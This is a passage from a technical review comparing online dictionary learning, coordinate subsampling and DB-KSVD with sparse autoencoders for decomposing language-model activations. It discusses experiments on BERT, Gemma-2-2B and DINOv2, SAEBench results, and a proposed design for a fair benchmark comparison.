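Unexplained variance fell by about a fifth, and nearly three times as many atoms were in use. This is encouraging, but neither the methods section nor Supplementary Note 16 gives the dictionary size, batch size, ε or the baseline's optimiser. The optimiser matters because Adam already corrects part of the imbalance between common and rare atoms. It is therefore unclear how large the improvement over a well-tuned SAE would be, or whether it would hold at a million atoms.

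Vafaii and colleagues keep some long-term information in only K numbers, the learned probabilities π_j that each atom is on. They use these to build a matrix with π_j on the diagonal and π_iπ_j everywhere else, which is what the average of αα^T would be if atoms switched on and off independently. This matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-one matrix, so the same identity inverts it with a single division instead of the b-by-b inverse.

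This correction accounts for how often atoms are active together by chance, but not for real associations. If two atoms are each active on one token in 1,000 and always appear together, their true entry is 0.001, but the approximate entry is 0.000001, so the update treats them as almost unrelated. Still, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 524,000 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, where the full A would take 1.1 TB, and feature quality kept improving up to that size. Their codes also differ, so this result doesn't show how much the approximate matrix reduces feature quality.

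### Subsampling coordinates

Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2016), in *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization*, reduced a different cost. They worked with brain scans in which each data vector had d = 200,000 coordinates, but they wanted only about 70 atoms. At each step, their method

1. picks a random fraction 1/r of the coordinates,
2. computes the code from those coordinates alone,
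3. adds αα^T to A as usual, and
4. updates only the chosen rows of B and D.

The arithmetic in a sweep falls from dK² to dK²/r, because each atom changes in only d/r coordinates. A stays the same size because it stores products of coefficients, and a code has K coefficients however many coordinates of x were used to compute it. This didn't matter for the brain scans, since A takes about 20 KB at 70 atoms.

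On 2 TB of brain scans, using 10% of the coordinates made the method about ten times faster at the same accuracy. *Stochastic Subsampling for Factorizing Huge Matrices* (Mensch, Mairal and colleagues, 2017) reported a 13-fold speed-up on the same data with an improved version, from about four hours to 20 minutes, and found r = 12 a good general choice. A shorter paper between the two, *Subsampled online matrix factorization with convergence guarantees* (Mensch, Mairal and colleagues, 2016), measured a speed-up close to 4 with r = 4 on patches from images with 224 colour channels.

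The original version doesn't converge. Each code is computed from a different random set of coordinates, so the codes stay noisy and the dictionary can keep oscillating around a solution. For each data vector, the later versions average the estimates of D^T x from every time the vector has come up, each computed from different coordinates. Mensch and colleagues prove that, with this averaging, the loss converges and every limit point of the dictionaries is a stationary point of the average loss on the data set. The proof also covers updating the dictionary with a single sweep.

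This guarantee is hard to use for transformer activations. It requires the data to repeat, so it doesn't cover a stream that supplies each activation only once. The averages take K numbers per activation, which is more than the activation itself whenever K exceeds d. For the worked configuration's 50 million activations and 4,096 atoms, they would take 819 GB, compared with 154 GB for the activations. The proof also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix D^T D stays above a positive constant, which is impossible when K exceeds d because this K × K matrix has rank at most d. The elastic net fixes this problem too.

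The speed-up would also be smaller. The Ks² term in the time needed to compute the codes doesn't depend on d, so Mensch and colleagues estimate that subsampling stops helping once r reaches about d/s². This limit is about 41 for the brain scans, where all 70 coefficients are non-zero, but only 1.4 for Gemma-2-2B with 40 active atoms. If batches are much smaller than K, the sweep takes most of the time, and subsampling only the sweep can still make training faster.

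The method suits brain scans because neighbouring points carry similar signals, so a tenth of them is usually enough. Activations in superposition have less of this redundancy. A tenth of Gemma-2-2B's coordinates is 230, which is about the minimum, ignoring constants, for recovering 40 active atoms out of 16,384, even with a nonlinear method. The codes would also depend heavily on whether the random selection included the few coordinates with huge values.

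## Results on transformer activations and comparison with sparse autoencoders

The best-controlled test of the online update used photographs rather than transformer activations. Experiments on language models have either applied the online method to BERT, an older kind of model, or used related algorithms that store less between batches.

### The 2010 comparison with gradient descent

Mairal and colleagues cut 1.25 million patches from a collection of natural photographs, trained on a million of them and tested on the rest. They tried three sizes of problem:

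| Patch | Width, d | Atoms, K | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, black and white | 64 | 256 | about 10 |
| 12 × 12, colour | 432 | 512 | about 40 |
| 16 × 16, black and white | 256 | 1,024 | about 40 |

They ran the same C++ program in three modes. The online mode used the method described above, and the batch mode went through the whole training set at every iteration. The third mode, stochastic gradient descent, differed from the online mode only in how it updated the dictionary. They plotted the loss on the test patches against training time on one processor core.

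The online mode reached every level of precision faster than the batch mode, and in many cases much faster, whether the batch mode used 10,000, 100,000 or a million patches.

Gradient descent did much better than the batch mode once Mairal and colleagues had tuned it. Its step size at batch t was a/(512t + b), with 512 patches per batch. They tried powers of ten for a and b, then refined the best pair by factors of two. With a = 200,000 and b = 400,000, gradient descent performed similarly to the online method on all three problems. Doubling a made the early part of the run worse, but the final loss was still good. Much smaller values of both a and b gave slightly worse final results, but only on the largest dictionary.

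The 2009 conference paper set the competing method's step size to a/(512t), without b. A large a made the first steps so big that the loss rose sharply, while a small a gave a poor final result. Part of the online method's original advantage therefore came from its competitor's weak schedule.

The remaining advantage was easier tuning, since the online method gave very good results over a wide range of its optional settings. Even this advantage may be smaller today. One pair of values for a and b worked on all three problems, and SAE training now uses Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and did not exist in 2010. However, all the patches had length one and came from the same photographs, so they varied much less than activations from different layers do.

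Different starting dictionaries led to almost the same test loss, and after 10 seconds the variation between runs was insignificant. This suggests that bad stationary points were not a practical problem for image patches. The runs could still have found different atoms.

### Direct use on BERT: word senses

Gábor Berend has used the online method on transformer activations for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. He introduced the approach for English in 2020, and *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2023) extended it to 17 other languages. Both studies use K = 3,000 and λ = 0.05, and the later one learns the dictionary with SPAMS and non-negative codes. A takes only 36 MB when K = 3,000.

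The models were BERT and XLM-R, which is multilingual. Both are encoder models, which process a whole sentence at once. Gemma, Llama and most other current language models are decoder models, which predict each token from the ones before it.

Berend starts from text in which people have labelled the sense of each word. For every sense and every atom, he calculates how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and takes the logarithm (pointwise mutual information, or PMI). For example, if an atom is active on 1% of words overall but on 20% of the words with a given sense, the basic PMI is log 20, or about 3. To classify a new word, he multiplies each active atom's coefficient by its PMI with each sense, adds up the products for each sense and picks the sense with the highest total.

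For comparison, he averaged the original dense activations for each sense and assigned each new word to the sense with the nearest average. The table gives the English F-scores, which combine precision and recall, for the last four layers.

| | Layer 21 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, dense | 74.39 | 74.87 | 74.45 | 73.58 |
| BERT, sparse | 77.45 | 77.60 | 77.86 | 76.21 |
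| XLM-R, dense | 69.29 | 67.87 | 67.48 | 64.50 |
| XLM-R, sparse | 74.51 | 74.50 | 74.26 | 70.06 |

The sparse codes did better at every layer, by about 3 points for BERT and 5 to 7 for XLM-R. Berend used a linear map to align each other language's activations with the English ones, then coded them with the English dictionary. With a separate model for each language, the average F-score was 68.47 with sparse codes and 66.96 with dense vectors, so the English atoms were useful even for activations from models trained separately on other languages.

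These results show that a few active atoms can preserve the information needed to tell word senses apart. The improvement may be due to the classifier rather than sparsity, because the dense and sparse versions used different classifiers. Training the same classifier on both versions would separate the two effects.

These results are also only indirect evidence about interpretability. The classifier combines evidence from all the active atoms, so it could work well even if no single atom matched a sense. A direct test would check how well each atom alone separates senses, and whether changing its coefficient changes the model's predictions. The study doesn't include an SAE, so it can't show which method gives better codes.

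### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Earlier work applied dictionary learning to word vectors, which represent each word by one vector whatever the context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors and computed the codes with FISTA. The vector for "apple" split mainly into atoms for technology, fruit, dessert and living things. The researchers could not identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of the atoms.

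Zhang and colleagues also used the code matrix A after training to group atoms that are often active together. They first divided each entry A[i,j] by √(A[i,i] A[j,j]), which puts common and rare atoms on the same scale. They then required answers to word analogies to match the relevant group, which raised accuracy on one set of vectors from 72.7% to 78.0%. The comparison was not entirely even, because this filter used information about the other words in each task and the standard approach doesn't. The online method already stores A, so it could produce such groups with little extra computation.

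Zeyu Yun and colleagues extended this work to BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for activations from all 12 layers of a model with d = 768. They reasoned that each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, so the same directions should appear in many layers. A shared dictionary lets researchers follow one atom's coefficient through the model.

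One atom came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the room". In the input layer its coefficient was about the same for all uses of "left", but by layer 4 it separated the verb from other uses almost perfectly. A classifier using only this coefficient reached an F-score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another atom responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layer 6, none of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern, but at layer 10, 95.5% did.

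Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to test their descriptions of atoms. An atom for lists of adjectives had a coefficient of 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with different positive adjectives and 5.3 with most of the adjectives masked. These are convincing examples of interpretable atoms, but they are selected, so we can't judge from them how interpretable the whole dictionary is.

The training procedure is close to the online method but stores much less. According to their appendix, each step does the following:

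1. Take a batch of 200 activations.
2. Compute non-negative codes with 1,000 iterations of FISTA.
3. Take one step on the dictionary, using only the diagonal of the curvature matrix to set the step sizes.

Each step's direction comes from the current batch, so this procedure has no equivalent of the stored cross matrix B or the off-diagonal entries of A. The appendix doesn't specify whether the diagonal accumulates over batches. It cites the paper on AdaGrad, an optimiser that accumulates squared gradients, but the diagonal of A contains squared coefficients. In either case, the procedure is a form of scaled gradient descent. It took about two days to process 40 million activations in 200,000 steps on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU.

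They also gave common words less weight in the dictionary update so that every word in the vocabulary would contribute equally. The online method could do this by dividing each activation's contributions to A and B by its token's frequency. This would stop words like "the" from dominating the statistics, but it would give very rare tokens a lot of weight.

### K-SVD at the scale of language models

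DB-KSVD, the parallel version of K-SVD from Valentin and colleagues, is the classical method tested most thoroughly on decoder models. They trained it on 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 4,096 or 16,384 atoms with 20, 40 or 80 active for each input, and repeated the tests on Pythia-160M.

DB-KSVD computes codes by matching pursuit and, like the original K-SVD, fits each atom and its coefficients to the residuals together.

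A small example shows how this differs from the online update. Suppose an atom points along (1, 0), and two activations use it with coefficients 2 and 1. Subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves residuals of (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the total squared error with this atom is 1.

- The online update keeps the coefficients and moves the atom to (0.981, 0.196). The error falls to 0.802.
- K-SVD moves the atom to (0.973, 0.230) and changes the coefficients to 1.95 and 1.20. The error falls to 0.764.

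Recomputing the coefficients for the online method's atom would reduce its error to 0.769, so the two atoms are almost equally good. K-SVD's advantage in this example comes mainly from updating the coefficients immediately.

Valentin and colleagues made three main changes to speed up the dictionary update. First, for each atom, they multiplied the matrix of residuals by its transpose and found only the leading eigenvector of the product, instead of computing a full singular value decomposition. The product is a d-by-d matrix however many activations use the atom. Second, 128 processor threads each updated a different atom at the same time, then shared the results before starting on the next 128. An atom's update couldn't use the changes being made to others in its group, but this didn't noticeably slow convergence. Third, each iteration used a new batch of 65,536 activations instead of the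 whole data set.

DB-KSVD therefore processes a stream much like the online method, but it keeps only the dictionary between batches. With 4,096 atoms and 20 active per token, an atom has an average of 320 examples in each batch, but a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 averages fewer than one. If an atom is used for only one activation in a batch, the update points it exactly along that activation's residual and discards its previous direction. The online method's stored statistics normally prevent this.

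The best-known result, a run of 40 batches in about 8 minutes, used 4,096 atoms with 20 active on a cloud machine with 128 virtual processors. At the reported speeds, the same run with 80 active atoms would take about 3 hours 45 minutes. With 16,384 atoms, it would take about 11 minutes for 20 active atoms and 28 minutes for 80. Valentin and colleagues explain that with fewer atoms, each atom is active on more activations, so the matrices in its update are larger.

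The DB-KSVD paper compares these times with those of ordinary K-SVD, not SAE training, so we can't conclude from the 8-minute result that DB-KSVD is faster than an SAE. Assuming batches of 4,096, the online method would need about 8 × 10¹³ multiplications for the problem that took DB-KSVD 8 minutes. DB-KSVD's complexity formula gives about four times as many, ignoring constant factors. The online method might therefore be at least as fast here, although it uses LARS, which is harder to run efficiently than DB-KSVD's matching pursuit.

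### Scores on SAEBench

Valentin and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the model still predict text when reconstructions replace its activations? |
| Sparse probing | Can a few atoms predict a known concept? |
| Automated interpretability | Does a short description written by a language model match when the atom is active? |
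| Absorption | Does a general atom fail to activate because a more specific one has taken over some of its cases? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Can removing a few atoms stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue? |
| Attribute–value entanglement | Can one change a single fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others? |

With 4,096 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on every measure except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. In a summary, the Stanford AI Lab calls the results competitive on all six measures, without mentioning this exception. Results with 16,384 atoms and on Pythia-160M were broadly similar, though absorption improved markedly with the larger dictionary.

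The weaker interpretability scores may be related to duplicate atoms. For each atom, Valentin and colleagues computed the largest cosine with any other atom. With 4,096 atoms, a noticeable group had values close to 1, especially when few atoms were active. The researchers didn't count cosines close to −1, which also indicate duplicates here because DB-KSVD's codes are signed.

To reduce duplication, a technique was adapted from Matryoshka SAEs, which divide the dictionary into groups of increasing size. The first 256 atoms are fitted to the activations, the next 256 to what remains, and so on, with each group receiving an equal share of the active atoms. This greatly reduced the dictionary's coherence and improved its scores on automated interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened its scores on loss recovered and spurious correlation removal.

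With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD's dictionary was already relatively incoherent, and the Matryoshka version did not significantly improve automated interpretability. This fits the idea that duplicates were the problem, but it is not strong evidence, because the Matryoshka grouping also changes other things, including which atoms represent broad patterns and which represent details.

Signed codes are another possible cause. On image models, about half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% for SAEs. If an atom represents two concepts, one for each sign, a single description fits only some of its examples. Training both methods with non-negative codes would test this.

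### Are SAEs already close to the best solution?

Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions. They also suggest that SAEs and K-SVD may both be close to the theoretical limit, since two very different ways of optimising a dictionary got similar scores. The similar scores are good evidence that SAEs are not far behind K-SVD on these measures at these sizes, but much weaker evidence that both are near a limit.

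DB-KSVD's dictionaries contained duplicate atoms, which take up space that other directions could fill, so at least the smaller dictionaries could probably have been improved. Matching DB-KSVD's performance therefore doesn't show that an SAE is near the optimum.

Tests on DINOv2, a family of image models, also showed differences. Unlike the SAEBench tests, these used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries. The results below are for 4,096 atoms with 32 active.

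| | Small model, SAE | Small model, DB-KSVD | Larger model, SAE | Larger model, DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Probing accuracy with one atom | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD left a third less variance unexplained than the SAE on the small model and about a tenth less on the larger one, so the SAE's reconstruction was not the best possible. But the SAE was better at representing an image class with a single atom. Matching pursuit may have favoured DB-KSVD, which had used it during training.

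Valentin and colleagues chose their training length partly because reconstruction stopped improving after about 1.3 million activations. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear only about 13 times in that sample. Such rare features have little effect on average reconstruction error, so the error can level off before a method has learned them. Equal scores at 4,096 or 16,384 atoms are therefore weak evidence about how well SAEs find rare features in much larger dictionaries.

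Similar scores don't mean that the methods found similar atoms. Adding the cosine between each SAE atom and its closest DB-KSVD atom to the comparison would help show whether they did. On artificial data, where the correct atoms are known, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAE atoms often pointed in the wrong directions. Real activations may be easier or harder, but this result is a reason not to assume that SAEs have nearly solved the problem.

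### A fair comparison with the online method

A limited search, mainly of papers since June 2025, found no run of the full online method on a current decoder model. Such a run would not need unusual hardware. Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms would be a sensible choice because DB-KSVD and SAE results already exist for both sizes.

The comparison should include at least three training methods:

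| Method | Codes during training | Dictionary update |
|---|---|---|
| Online method | LARS | A and B from the whole stream |
| Gradient control | LARS | Adam, using the current batch |
| SAE | Learned encoder | Adam, using the current batch |

The gradient control matters because the online method differs from an SAE in both its codes and its dictionary update. If the online method and the gradient control do equally well, as they did on image patches, there is little reason to store A, and any advantage over the SAE would come from better codes. DB-KSVD would be a useful fourth method, since it has good codes but keeps no statistics between batches.

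All methods should receive the same shuffled activations, with the same centring and scaling, and use the same K, the same average number of active atoms s, and non-negative codes. Each method should also get the same number of tuning runs, since the 2009 and 2010 experiments show how much the baseline's step size can affect the result.

The online method uses more compute per activation than an SAE. With 16,384 atoms and batches of 4,096, it takes about 9.7 encoder passes per activation, compared with 6 for an ordinary SAE step. An SAE could process about 81 million activations with the compute the online method needs for 50 million, and an SAE with optimised sparse operations would have a larger advantage. It is best to report results at both equal data and equal compute, and to plot held-out error against actual running time.

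At test time, every dictionary's codes should be computed with the same solver, such as LARS, with λ adjusted separately for each dictionary to give the same s. Because the ℓ₁ penalty shrinks coefficients, one should then refit the active coefficients by least squares, keeping them non-negative, before measuring the error. A second test should freeze each dictionary and train an encoder of the same design for it, because a dictionary that is better only with LARS may be of little use to someone who needs fast codes.

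**Reconstruction and model loss.** The basic measure is squared error on held-out documents. The next is the language model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. Benchmarks often report the latter as a fraction of the damage that would result from setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

This can hide meaningful differences. Suppose the original loss is 3 and setting the activations to zero raises it to 10. Reconstructions with losses of 3.07 and 3.14 would score 99% and 98%, although the second increases the loss by twice as much. The increase in loss should be reported too.

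Measuring agreement between runs requires several runs of each method, perhaps five, with different random seeds. One can pair atoms from two runs, using each atom only once, and report the average cosine between paired atoms. Otherwise, several duplicates could match the same atom and make the agreement look too high. The overlap between active atoms should also be measured, since similar dictionaries can still give different codes. The same comparison between methods would show whether the online method and the SAE find the same atoms.

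Stored statistics should help most with atoms that are absent from most batches. Average error is a poor test of this, so results should be separated by how often atoms are active. Adding artificial features with known directions and frequencies, as in the 2026 experiment on preconditioned SAEs, would test it more directly.

All six SAEBench measures are worth reporting, because no single score captures the trade-offs seen so far. It would also help to include a dictionary of 4,096 or 16,384 randomly chosen activations, scaled to length one and coded with LARS. If this untrained dictionary scores nearly as well as the others on some measure, we can learn little about the training methods from a tie on that measure.

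Based on operation count, one online run with 16,384 atoms and 50 million activations would take about five hours on a GPU that performs a trillion multiplications per second. Running five seeds on that GPU would take about a day, or several days if LARS runs inefficiently.
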